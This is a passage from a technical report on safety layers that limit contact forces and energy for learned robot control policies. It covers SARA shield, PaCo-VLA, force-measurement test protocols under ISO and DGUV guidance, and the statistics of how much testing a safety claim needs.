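m × v·u ≤ γ × (E_max − ½ × m × ‖v‖²).

The left side of the inequality is the power going into the motion, and the right side is proportional to the energy still available. At each step, a small optimisation finds the acceleration that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the policy's own. Far below the limit, most commands pass unchanged. Near the limit, the arm can speed up only gently, and at the limit it cannot speed up at all.

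Mulkana and colleagues used this method for the filter in their handover trials, with a limit of 0.30 J and an assumed mass of 0.93 kg for the arm and gripper. Because the mass is fixed, their barrier function amounts to a speed cap of √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) = 0.80 m/s. The filter scales faster commands down to that speed and leaves the others unchanged. The method is more useful when the layer recalculates the energy of the whole arm from its joint angles, because the permitted speed then changes with the pose.

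The filter removed the late bursts of speed that random variation had caused in simulation. However, the standard's collision model doesn't support Mulkana and colleagues' claim that the filter also keeps the contact force below 50 N. With their assumed mass, an impact at 0.80 m/s gives about 130 N on a free hand and 210 N on a clamped one. The measured forces stayed below 10 N, probably because the policy had learned to arrive slowly. Guaranteeing a force below 50 N on a clamped hand would require an energy limit of about 0.017 J. The assumed mass also seems low for an arm and gripper together. If the true effective mass were 3 kg, the arm would have 0.97 J of kinetic energy at the same speed.

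Most filters of this kind for VLAs serve purposes other than limiting how hard the robot may press. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two such filters, one that prevents collisions and another that enforces rules based on the meaning of the scene. Neither modifies the underlying policy.

### SARA shield

All the layers so far limit the robot without considering where people are, or at most consider which body part is closest. SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, calculates whether a contact is possible in the next moment, whether it could clamp someone, and how much energy the robot would bring to it. In their tests on a real arm, it repeated the following steps about 167 times a second:

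1. Take the next 6 milliseconds of the intended motion and add a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. Calculate all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy before the robot has stopped, allowing for measurement errors, delays and a top speed of 1.6 m/s. Do the same for each section of the arm.
3. If these spaces don't overlap, accept the motion, because no contact is possible.
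4. If they do overlap, determine whether the contact would certainly be free or could be constrained.
5. Compare the kinetic energy of that section of the arm with the limit for the body part, the robot's shape and the type of contact.
6. If the whole motion passes, including the braking, execute the 6 milliseconds. Otherwise, carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The robot begins at rest and takes each step only if it already has a verified way to stop afterwards. If the assumptions hold, it therefore always has a safe option. This makes the shield somewhat conservative. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand could travel 32 cm in that time, so the shield treats a hand 30 cm away as one the robot might touch.

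The shield counts a contact as constrained unless it can rule out clamping. It rules out clamping if the body part can't reach the table or wall in time, if the gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part, or if every point on that section of the arm is moving away from the surface. It checks every point because one part of the section may be swinging towards the surface while the closest point moves away. The shield applies similar checks to gaps between two sections of the arm. If both of a person's hands could be in the same gap, it adds their thicknesses and uses the lower energy limit.

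Engineers should check some of the shield's energy limits before reusing them. For a hand that can recoil, the shield allows 2.0 J from a wedge but only 0.49 J from a blunt surface. The wedge limit covers only skin injury, so a wedge could cause considerable pain without exceeding it. Engineers should use 0.49 J for both.

### How much speed the shield preserves

To compare safety methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a motionless robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have moved along its path under each method, as a percentage of how far it would have moved with no protection.

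| Method | Blunt gripper | Sharp gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Track the person and stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when someone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Set the speed from the effective mass, assuming a motionless person | 83.4% | 80.4% |
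| SARA shield, treating every contact as constrained | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

On the real arm, with people who could see and react to it, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last possible moment.

The gain from distinguishing free from constrained contact is clear for sharp grippers. The ten-point gain for blunt grippers is puzzling because the published energy limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain it.

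A sharp gripper barely slowed the robot, which is a more useful result for learned policies. Most possible contacts were free contacts, which have fairly high limits. A robot with this shield could therefore treat everything in its gripper as an edge and lose little speed. However, a kitchen knife may be sharper than the edge used in the injury tests.

### What the collision tests covered

Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a force gauge that imitated five clamped body parts, with four gripper shapes and five repetitions of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They calculated the force limits for sharp shapes from the energy limits, which gives about 55 N for an edge on a hand.

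For free contact, they let the arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and calculated the pendulum's energy from how high it swung. Again, no reading exceeded the limit. This test is weaker evidence about the robot's own energy, because the pendulum can gain at most the energy the robot brings and may gain much less. The readings at higher speeds were well below the limit, which the researchers suspect is because the collisions were less elastic than they had assumed.

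In the gauge tests, the researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand. The results therefore show that the shield controls energy correctly when it has the right position, but not whether a camera would supply that position.

The shield also limits only the impact. To stop the robot from pressing afterwards, the researchers used a separate force sensor on the gripper, and the robot took up to 100 milliseconds to react. A robot without such a sensor would need one of the other contact detection methods or a limit on how hard its motors can press.

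The proof assumes that a system tracks the person with a known maximum error and delay, which the experiments achieved with motion capture. It also assumes that the person's body moves towards the robot no faster than 1.6 m/s, although a startled person could well pull a hand across the robot's path faster than that. Finally, it assumes that the shield has a map of every fixed surface that could clamp someone, and that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. A factory can meet most of these conditions, but they are harder to meet in a home, where chairs move, cupboard doors open and nobody wears motion-capture markers.

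### Braking without confusing the policy

A safety layer can push a learned policy into situations that never appeared in its training. A barrier function that steers the arm around a person may leave it in an unfamiliar pose, where the policy's next action chunk is unreliable.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, adapted the reachability approach to avoid this. Their layer turns the whole action chunk into a smooth path and then only slows or stops the arm along it. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or fast.

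In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, the policy succeeded in 69% of runs when the layer forbade any contact with the ball, compared with 4% under a barrier function. When the layer allowed low-energy contact, success rose to 72%. Success was 70% with what appears to be the same path planner and no safety checks, so the checks themselves had almost no effect on success. An ordinary controller without protection reached 91%, which suggests that converting chunks into a new path lowers the success rate.

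Römer and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot that took blocks from a moving hand and fed a person with a fork. The feeding task is harder to justify because the fork's tines are sharp and none of the injury studies behind the energy limits tested the inside of a mouth.

### A shield for a VLA that must press

SARA shield decides how fast an arm may arrive. Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, address what happens during deliberate contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Their VLA doesn't command the motors directly. It proposes which object to work on, which stage the task has reached, and how the arm should yield. The arm then behaves like a virtual mass, spring and damper:

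M × a + D × v + K × x = F.

Here F is the measured contact force, and x, v and a are the displacement, velocity and acceleration relative to a reference motion. The VLA proposes the mass M, damping D and stiffness K, and the shield checks them 250 times a second.

The shield first clips each value to a fixed range. Stiffness, for example, may not exceed 2,000. It then prevents the virtual mass from rising too quickly, because a sudden increase adds energy to the motion. The rule is

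2D − (M_new − M_old) / Δt ≥ 4,

where Δt is the 4 milliseconds between checks. With a damping of 50, the mass may grow by at most 0.38 kg per step. If the VLA proposes a bigger jump, the shield raises the damping, and if that isn't enough it shrinks the jump.

An energy tank supplies the energy for any remaining increase in mass or stiffness. Suppose the VLA outputs a stiffness increase from 500 to 1,500 N/m, and the shield's calculation uses a maximum displacement of 5 cm. The extra spring energy is ½ × 1,000 × 0.05² = 1.25 J, and a safety factor of 1.2 raises this to 1.5 J. If the tank has only 1 J available, the shield applies two-thirds of the increase and stops at about 1,170 N/m.

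A separate monitor reads the force/torque sensor. At a sideways force of 15 N it slows the arm to 40% of its speed, and at 25 N it stops the arm. If the VLA's latest proposal is more than 0.3 seconds old, the shield ignores it, lowers the arm's stiffness and pauses the task.

Cao and colleagues tested three controllers on a real arm, with 30 attempts each at inserting a connector:

| Controller | Connector made contact | Connector fully inserted |
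|---|---|---|
| PaCo-VLA | 30 | 27 |
| Energy tank | 20 | 18 |
| Same kind of shield, without the VLA's understanding of the scene | 16 | 11 |

PaCo-VLA also inserted a car-charging plug in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 for π0.5.

These results show that the VLA's proposals help with the task, but they don't show gentler contact, because none of the three controllers exceeded the force thresholds in any of the 90 connector trials. PaCo-VLA stayed within its limits in 95.3% of simulated runs, compared with 99.5% for the energy tank. The shield's rule on changes in mass kept all 1,000 deliberately bad proposals from breaking the energy condition, and about half broke it without the rule. But Cao and colleagues point out that passivity limits energy exchange, not peak force.

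All the trials involved objects, and the settings would need to change for use near people. A virtual spring of 2,000 N/m displaced by 5 cm presses with 100 N. The tank starts with 10 J, about 20 times ISO's energy limit for a hand. The force monitor is closer to what is needed to protect a person, but it requires a wrist sensor that many robots don't have.

### How the layers fail

| Layer | What it needs to measure | What it guarantees | Typical failure |
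|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Joint angles | Maximum speed | A heavy or sharp load makes that speed dangerous |
| Torque or gap cap | Joint angles, and accurate motor torque | Maximum steady push at a given distance | High force close to a joint |
| Energy tank | Joint speeds and motor torques | Maximum energy from the motors | High steady force, or a tank that starts too full |
| Energy barrier function | Joint angles and speeds, and the masses | Maximum kinetic energy | Wrong mass |
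| SARA shield | The same, plus people and surfaces | Impact energy below the limit for each body part | Lost tracking |
| PaCo-VLA's shield | Joint angles and wrist force | Passive behaviour and bounded stiffness | Hard first impact, or contact behind the wrist |

Lost tracking is the most serious failure for SARA shield, because its higher speeds depend on the person's position. If the camera loses someone it was following, the software can detect that and slow the arm to a worst-case speed, such as the 0.10 m/s calculated earlier for a sharp edge and a clamped hand. It is worse if the camera never detected the person, for instance a child behind a kitchen counter, because the shield would treat the space as empty and run the arm at full speed. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial sites assume the worst case rather than adapt their limits to tracked people, partly because the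 technology isn't reliable enough.

Any layer that treats the gripper as blunt fails when the robot is holding a knife, because the joint angles don't indicate what is in the gripper. A robot that can't reliably recognise sharp objects should therefore assume it is holding one.

An unexpected weight causes smaller errors, but it affects more of the layers. If the Schunk arm picks up a 2 kg pan while the software is set for an empty gripper, a calculated energy of 0.49 J is really 0.72 J. It is also dangerous if the pan slips out while the motors are still supporting its weight, because they then push the empty gripper upwards with about 20 N.

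Humanoids are a problem for every layer that relies on stopping, because a two-legged robot that suddenly freezes may fall over. SARA shield's proof treats a stationary robot as safe, which is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table. If a 35 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 J, hundreds of times the limit for a hand.

One answer is to give the robot a safer resting position than standing. Agility Robotics presented its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026 as designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot moves out of a person's way, stands still or drops to its knees, depending on the situation. Kneeling takes time and needs clear floor, so the robot has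 to detect the person early. A shield for such a robot would have to verify the whole movement down to the floor, including whether a knee could land on someone's foot. Thumm and colleagues list humanoids as future work.

The layers fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. A robot without touch sensing can keep a low cap on pressing force at all times and move slowly by default. It can move faster while tracking works and return to the slow default when tracking fails.

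### Do safety layers prevent useful contact?

Robots that care for people have to push on them. Lifting a 60 kg patient takes about 590 N, so a robot with a layer that caps the force of each arm at 140 N could not do it. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that overly cautious speed limits and separation rules can prevent useful contact, and that robots built only to avoid people may stop too often to be helpful. They add that if the policy keeps proposing unsafe motions, a filter may intervene abruptly or find no permitted command.

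The test results partly address this objection. SARA shield preserved more than 90% of the robot's progress, and braking along the planned path barely changed the success rate. When Cao and colleagues added a safety check to π0.5 in simulation, the share of runs within the limits rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, and task success stayed at 26.4%. So a well-designed layer need not make a robot much less capable, at least in tasks where contact with people is occasional or light.

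Lifting is different because the high force is the purpose of the contact, so whether the robot can lift depends on which quantity is limited. A force of 590 N spread over 600 square centimetres of padded arm produces an average pressure of only about 1 N/cm², so a pressure limit would allow the lift where a force limit would forbid it. A limit on kinetic energy would also allow it, because 70 kg of patient and robot arm moving at 5 cm per second have less than 0.09 J. An energy tank sized for impacts would prevent the lift, because raising the patient by 10 cm takes 59 J, about 120 times the limit for a hand.

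The layer also has to distinguish the intended contact from all others. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a way to do this for objects. An operator steers a humanoid remotely while a filter uses the robot's depth camera to keep it away from everything around it except one object the operator selects. A care robot could similarly exempt the contact between its forearms and the patient's back and knees. That contact would still need its own limits on pressure and speed, and the usual limits should apply everywhere else. The policy shouldn't choose the exemption by itself, because a mistake would remove the protection where the robot is touching someone.

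Pagliarani and colleagues recommend building safety into the policy from the start, so that the filter seldom has to act, and giving the robot a soft, light body that limits the harm when the filter fails. They also call for a defined fallback. A robot lifting a patient can't fall back on stopping, going limp or backing away, since each would leave the patient hanging or drop them. It would have to lower the patient slowly onto a surface, and before each movement the layer would have to verify that the robot can still do so. None of these studies has tested such a layer on a robot lifting a person.

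## Measuring contact forces on the finished robot

The limits in a safety layer depend on estimates of mass, stiffness and delay, and several real arms have hit harder than the collision model predicted. Therefore, before people work beside a robot, an engineer drives it into a measuring instrument, as Thumm and colleagues did with SARA shield. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, report that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires physical measurement for industrial robots and rules out simulation or calculation as a substitute.

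### The instrument

The instrument imitates one body part at a time. The robot hits a plate that slides on guides and compresses a spring, and a load cell behind the spring measures the force. A rubber pad on the plate imitates soft tissue, and a thin film on top of the pad records the pressure.

The engineer chooses the spring and pad to match the body part. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives these combinations, among others:

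| Body region | Spring | Rubber pad |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 150 N/mm | 7 mm, hard (70 Shore A) |
| Face, hand | 75 N/mm | 7 mm, hard |
| Forearm | 40 N/mm | 7 mm, hard |
| Chest | 25 N/mm | 7 mm, hard |
| Upper arm | 30 N/mm | 14 mm, softer (30 Shore A) |
| Abdomen | 10 N/mm | 21 mm, very soft (10 Shore A) |

Two documents describe how to use such instruments. The older is the Robotic Industries Association's US technical report TR R15.806, *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018). The newer is ISO/PAS 5672, *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023). Neither seems to have a replacement yet. The American standards store still listed TR R15.806 as the most recent version in July 2026, and the British catalogue listed the ISO document as current in September. However, TR R15.806 supplements the 2012 edition of the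 US robot safety standard, and A3, the US automation association, has since published a 2025 edition. Annex N of ISO 10218-2:2025 draws on TR R15.806.

ISO/PAS 5672 covers professional robots in industry and services. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although ISO allows testers to use its methods on them where appropriate. It also doesn't explain how to find the contacts that need testing, which is the hardest part with a learned policy.

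### Running the test

Both documents are for sale, but the EU-funded project COVR published free protocols with much of the same content. The steps for a clamped body part in COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) are roughly these:

1. Install the final software, gripper and objects, and let the robot warm up for an hour. Switch off any protection that isn't safety-rated, meaning that it doesn't meet the reliability standards for safety functions.
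2. Fix the instrument to a stiff stand at the point of contact, with its plate square to the robot's motion.
3. Move the robot back far enough to reach full speed before it hits the plate.
4. Start recording and run the robot into the instrument.
5. Filter out electrical noise and subtract the reading of the unloaded instrument.
6. Read the highest force in the first half second after contact, which is the peak value, and the highest force after that, which is the sustained value.
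7. Read the highest pressure from the film.
8. Repeat the run twice.

The robot fails if any of the three runs exceeds a force or pressure limit, even if the average is below it. The engineer then slows the robot or changes the design and starts again.

The kind of film that COVR describes records only the highest pressure during the contact, not when it occurred. The reading therefore applies to both phases of the contact and must meet the lower limit, the one for sustained contact. A quick force measurement beforehand can save film, because a robot that exceeds the force limit fails regardless of the pressure.

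A fixed instrument imitates a clamped body part. For a body part that can recoil, COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) uses the same fixed instrument and multiplies the measured peak by

R = √(m_H / (m_H + m_R)), where m_R = (2/π) × F × T / v.

Here m_H is the mass of the body part, F the measured peak force, T the time from first touch to the peak, and v the robot's speed. The second formula estimates the robot's effective mass from the measurement. If the Schunk arm hits the hand instrument at 0.50 m/s and the force peaks at 280 N after 12 milliseconds, the formula gives about 4.3 kg, as expected.

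The result depends heavily on the mass chosen for the body part. With the 5 kg that COVR lists for a hand, the 280 N reading becomes about 206 N. With the 0.6 kg from ISO/TS 15066, it becomes 98 N. The larger mass is more cautious and is close to the mass of a hand on a tensed arm.

### How far to trust three readings

Three repeats are few for a measurement that varies as much as contact force. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a force of 98 ± 44 N over 60 collisions between a robot and a measuring instrument at 0.40 m/s. The paper attributes the spread to slight misalignment and to when exactly the robot received its stop command. If the readings followed a normal distribution with that spread, about one in six would exceed 140 N, and three repeats would more often than not include no reading that high.

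Measuring devices can also give different readings for the same contact. The German institute IFA applied identical loads to devices from several makers and found that peak force readings typically differed by 5 to 10% (*Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety*, 2021). Three devices differed by 5% on average in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022). Hartmann and colleagues cite comparisons with differences of hundreds of newtons, which may be partly due to variation in the stand, the contact shape or the speed. Even with a carefully mounted instrument, it is sensible to keep measured forces at least 10% below the limit.

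### Why the bare arm is not enough

RIA warns that a robot sold as collaborative should not be considered safe "out of the box". Its safety depends partly on the gripper, the object it holds and how the arm reacts to a collision. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports 2,250 collision measurements on three robots, with different stop settings, collision reactions, impact directions and speeds. It concludes that measurements on the installed robot are indispensable.

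According to DGUV, European machinery law similarly treats the arm alone as partly completed machinery, and the CE mark applies to the whole system, including tools and workpieces. COVR requires a separate test for each combination of tool, object and safety settings.

### Where to test when the path isn't fixed

A learned policy has no fixed path, so the risk assessment can't list every contact point in advance. The engineer therefore needs another way to choose the tests.

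One option is to test the robot without the policy, using the worst pose, speed and tool that the safety layer permits. A script drives the arm at the layer's speed cap and keeps moving the target forward after contact, as a faulty policy might. This fits well with DGUV's rules, which allow only safety-rated limits to count during a measurement and otherwise require worst-case assumptions. A policy's training to touch gently isn't safety-rated, so the test shouldn't rely on it.

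A map of measured forces can help find the worst pose, which isn't obvious. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* maps force only by height and distance from the base, because turning the arm around its base made no difference. The researchers measured 27 positions three times each, then checked the fitted map at further positions, for a total of 98 measurements per robot. A map like this covers only one direction of impact, so sideways blows need their own measurements.

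Worst-case tests miss any hazard that the layer doesn't limit, such as a finger caught in the gripper or a dropped mug. They also don't measure how the robot behaves if the layer fails. And a useful robot may fail them because of a pose that its policy never uses.

Engineers can also run the policy many times, log its contacts and reproduce them on the instrument. This shows what the robot does in practice and can reveal contacts nobody thought of, such as an elbow that swings towards the person whenever the cup is on the left. But it easily misses rare events. PAC-ACT's hard contacts occurred in 6% of its episodes, and ten runs would more often than not miss behaviour that rare. The runs also cover only the scenes and software version tested.

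A simulator can search for bad contacts much faster, by moving the person and objects around to find where the robot hits hardest. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes such a search for conventional robot workplaces. The engineer then reproduces the worst contacts on the real robot, using the same joint angles, speed and targets. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 accepts simulation as a way to find possible collision points.

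The weakness of this method is that the simulator may rank contacts wrongly, either because its surfaces are too rigid or because its images differ from what the real cameras record. Reproducing a single contact is therefore not enough. If the forces measured on the instrument put the ten worst simulated contacts in a completely different order, the search has probably missed others that are just as bad.

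The worst-case test should decide whether the robot passes, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the policy will do. Logged runs and simulation are most useful for adding contacts to the list.

### A test plan for handing objects to a seated person

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg and a virtual spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m hands objects across a table to a healthy adult. Its safety layer caps the speed at 0.25 m/s up to 30 cm above the table, and at 0.08 m/s above that, where the person's face could be. The layer also keeps the target position within 3 cm of the arm, which limits the steady pressing force to 30 N. The policy is allowed to handle only blunt objects.

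The table shows four body parts with the instrument at matching positions. Each limit is the lower of the value in DGUV's list, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted, and the value Behrens and colleagues proposed. The expected peaks come from the collision model for a clamped body part, with the elbow bent and a 0.5 kg mug in the gripper.

| Body part and position | Speed | Expected peak | Peak limit | Sustained limit | Pressure limit |
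|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand, on the table | 0.25 m/s | 149 N | 250 N | 140 N | 170 N/cm² |
| Forearm, on the table edge | 0.25 m/s | 109 N | 170 N | 100 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Breastbone, 25 cm above the table, against the chair back | 0.25 m/s | 86 N | 110 N | 80 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Cheek, 35 cm above the table, against a headrest | 0.08 m/s | 48 N | 65 N | 40 N | 40 N/cm² |

The engineer tests each of the four body parts with an empty gripper, with the mug, and with a wooden spoon whose handle points forward. Each combination is tested with the elbow bent and with the arm as straight as the layer allows, because a straight arm acts much heavier when it pushes along its length. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cases, or 72 runs with three repeats. In each run, the script keeps pushing for five seconds after contact.

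Another ten contacts come from the policy. Five are the hardest from logged runs with a dummy in the chair, and five are the worst from a simulated search. Repeating each contact three times adds 30 measurements. The total of 102 is about as many as the force map needed for one robot, so the plan is feasible.

The robot passes if the highest reading in every case is at least 10% below its limit. DGUV also calls for a way to free the person in every trapping situation, such as a switch that opens the arm's brakes. The tester should try it while the arm is pressing on the instrument.

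The spoon would probably fail. If its handle touches the forearm over 1 cm², the expected peak force of 103 N produces 103 N/cm², twice the pressure limit. That pressure would also exceed the limits for the chest and the cheek. If the test used a film that records pressure over time, the spoon might pass on the forearm and chest, since people tolerate more pressure in a brief impact. Otherwise the robot has to hold spoons the other way round or move more slowly while holding them.

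The plan assumes that nobody rests their head on the table. The model predicts a force of about 150 N on a clamped cheek at 0.25 m/s, more than twice the limit. If the person might doze off there, the lower speed cap has to apply everywhere.

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, because the safety settings are often part of it. For a learned policy, this could mean repeating the tests after every update. The 72 scripted runs don't involve the policy, so it is reasonable to keep their results as long as the safety layer, the arm and the set of objects stay the same. The other 30 runs need repeating. DGUV also recommends yearly inspections and notes that crashes, repairs and worn joints or brakes can change the forces.

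### Common errors

Many companies use the wrong spring. DGUV's 2017 guidance allows testers to use the 75 N/mm spring for everything if the robot can't reach the head or neck, because changing springs had made little difference in practice. Later work contradicts this. According to IFA's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots*, companies that use only the two hardest springs misjudge the hazard and may choose settings that load people more than permitted. The collision model suggests they would overestimate the load instead, since a spring three times too stiff raises the predicted peak force by about 70%. The two may disagree because a real arm detects a stiff obstacle sooner than soft flesh and so stops earlier. IFA proposes five springs from 10 to 150 N/mm to cover the whole body, and found that 25 N/mm with the hard pad imitates the forearm muscle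 well. The older table gives a stiffer 40 N/mm, so a careful tester might try both.

An instrument that slides or bends its stand reads too low. COVR requires the stand to be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, so a hand measurement needs a stand of at least 1,500 N/mm. Such a stand lowers the model's peak force by only about 2%. A stand only as stiff as the spring would lower it by 29%, enough to turn a failure into a pass.

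A sensor with too small a range can't measure the hardest contacts. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* discarded every reading above 500 N, the most its device could measure. That is reasonable when fitting a curve, but in a safety test such a reading is a clear failure. COVR recommends sensors calibrated to three times the highest limit. Pressure films can also saturate. Hartmann and colleagues report that flat films bulge under rounded or sharp tools and show false pressure peaks.

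Results are hard to compare when testers use different filters. DGUV specifies a 100 Hz cut-off and COVR specifies 200 Hz, so a test report should state which filter the tester used.

With a learned policy, the instrument can also change the robot's behaviour. A metal box on a stand looks nothing like a forearm, and the policy may slow down, steer around it or try to pick it up. A low reading would then show only that the policy avoided the box. Dressing the instrument in a sleeve and glove makes it look more human, but thick fabric cushions the impact. In the 60-impact test, the researchers estimated that forces would have been about 20% higher without the layer of foam on the instrument.

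Replaying recorded commands avoids the problem during the approach, because the policy no longer controls the arm. After contact, a live policy might push harder or back away in response to the stopped joints, which a recording can't reproduce. The tester could instead run the policy on recorded camera images and live joint angles, although that combination may be unlike anything in its training. The scripted worst case avoids both problems, provided the script makes the arm push as hard as the safety layer allows.

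## How much evidence a learned policy needs

Suppose the arm that hands objects to a seated person passes all 102 measurements in its test plan. The 72 scripted runs cover the contacts that the safety layer permits, provided the engineer found the worst pose and the worst object. They don't measure how often the policy will drop a mug on someone's hand or close the gripper on a finger. To estimate that, an assessor has to run the policy many times, count the violations and calculate what the count implies about the true rate.

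### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance of a violation in one trial, and assume that the trials don't affect one another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as p grows, and at some value of p it would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a policy completes n trials without a violation, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit is 6% after 50 clean trials and 1% after 300.

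The 95% confidence level means that a policy with a rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular policy's rate is below 3/n isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

To show that the violation rate is below 1%, an assessor needs about 300 trials if there are no violations, 470 if there is one and 630 if there are two. The assessor also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the record looks good enough will eventually pass an unsafe robot.

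PAC-ACT, the policy trained with a force penalty, exceeded 60 N in 3 of 50 simulated episodes, a rate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. If the true rate were 1.3%, three or more violations would occur in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 16.5%, three or fewer would be equally rare. So 50 episodes are too few to distinguish a policy that exceeds 60 N about once in 80 attempts from one that does so about once in six.

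The ContactRL handovers look much stronger, with 360 pickups and no force above 10 N. The rule of three gives a rate below 0.8%. But only 12 people took part, with 30 handovers each, and handovers to the same person tend to resemble one another. Someone who holds their hand unusually high does so every time. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

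where m is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With r = 0.1, the 360 handovers are worth about 92 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%. With r = 0.5, they are worth 23, and the bound is 12%. At r = 1 there are really only 12 trials, and up to 22% of people could be of a kind that the robot hurts. For the same total number of handovers, 360 people with one each would be far better evidence than 12 people with 30 each.

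A count of violations also ignores how close the other trials came to the limit. If the limit is 50 N, a series in which every peak is below 10 N and one with peaks of 48 N both have zero violations, though the first is more reassuring. Assessors should therefore report all the peak forces. Even then, they can't safely extrapolate from mild contacts to severe ones, because the severe ones may have a different cause, such as the sudden bursts of speed that ContactRL's policy showed in simulation.

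All these bounds apply only to the conditions in the trials. A bound from trials with healthy, careful volunteers who expected the robot applies only to similar people who also expect it. Pagliarani and colleagues say that a safety claim should specify the intended users, task, environment and permitted kinds of contact, along with any training or protective equipment it assumes.

### Why testing can't reach a performance level

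Machinery engineers expect failures to be far rarer than one in a hundred. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, by its dangerous failures per hour. The grade is the performance level, from a (lowest) to e. Applying the rule of three to hours instead of trials shows how long a test without a single failure would have to run:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show the upper limit |
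|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

Three million hours is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand robots. Every change to the policy would restart the count. If each ContactRL handover took 30 seconds, the study amounted to three hours of operation. Three hours without a violation show only that the rate is below one per hour, and that bound is a million times the upper limit for level d.

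The comparison is slightly unfair, because a policy pushing too hard isn't the same event as a safety function failing. But it shows why nobody establishes level d by running the machine and waiting to see whether it fails.

Engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the parts and how they are connected. Suppose two separate circuits each monitor the arm's speed, either one can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If a self-test every morning catches any existing fault, the monitor is lost only when both circuits fail on the same eight-hour day, which would happen by coincidence less than once in a billion hours. A shared cause, such as a voltage surge that destroys both circuits, is more likely. If 2% of failures have a shared cause, the speed monitor fails about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is within level d.

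This calculation needs parts with known failure rates, faults that are mostly independent, and logic simple enough for a person to check completely. A VLA with 3 billion parameters has none of these. Running two copies of it wouldn't help, because both would make the same mistake on the same image.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets the levels for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, the previous edition required level d for practically every safety-related control function. The new edition gives each function its own default level. The default is c for an emergency stop, and d for a protective stop and for a reduced-speed limit of at most 0.25 m/s. A designer may choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

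The edition also creates a class of very weak robots, Class I, for which level b is usually enough. According to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British publication of part 1, whether a robot qualifies depends partly on a prescribed test of the maximum force its arm can exert. A small arm that can't press hard may therefore need much less evidence that its electronics are reliable, which is a good reason to choose a weaker arm where the task allows it.

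### Putting the safety claim on a small layer

Assessors usually make no safety claim about the policy. They assume that it may output anything, and show that a small, non-learned layer still keeps the contact within limits.

Suppose the policy tries to press too hard once an hour, which would be terrible behaviour near people. Its safety layer fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a self-test each morning finds the fault. If the robot works eight hours a day, a broken layer goes unnoticed for about four working hours on average, so people would be pressed too hard about four times per million hours. Without the self-test, the hard presses would continue every hour until someone noticed, so the test matters almost as much as the layer's failure rate.

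*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), an international technical report, distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A force limiter beneath a learned policy is an example of the second case.

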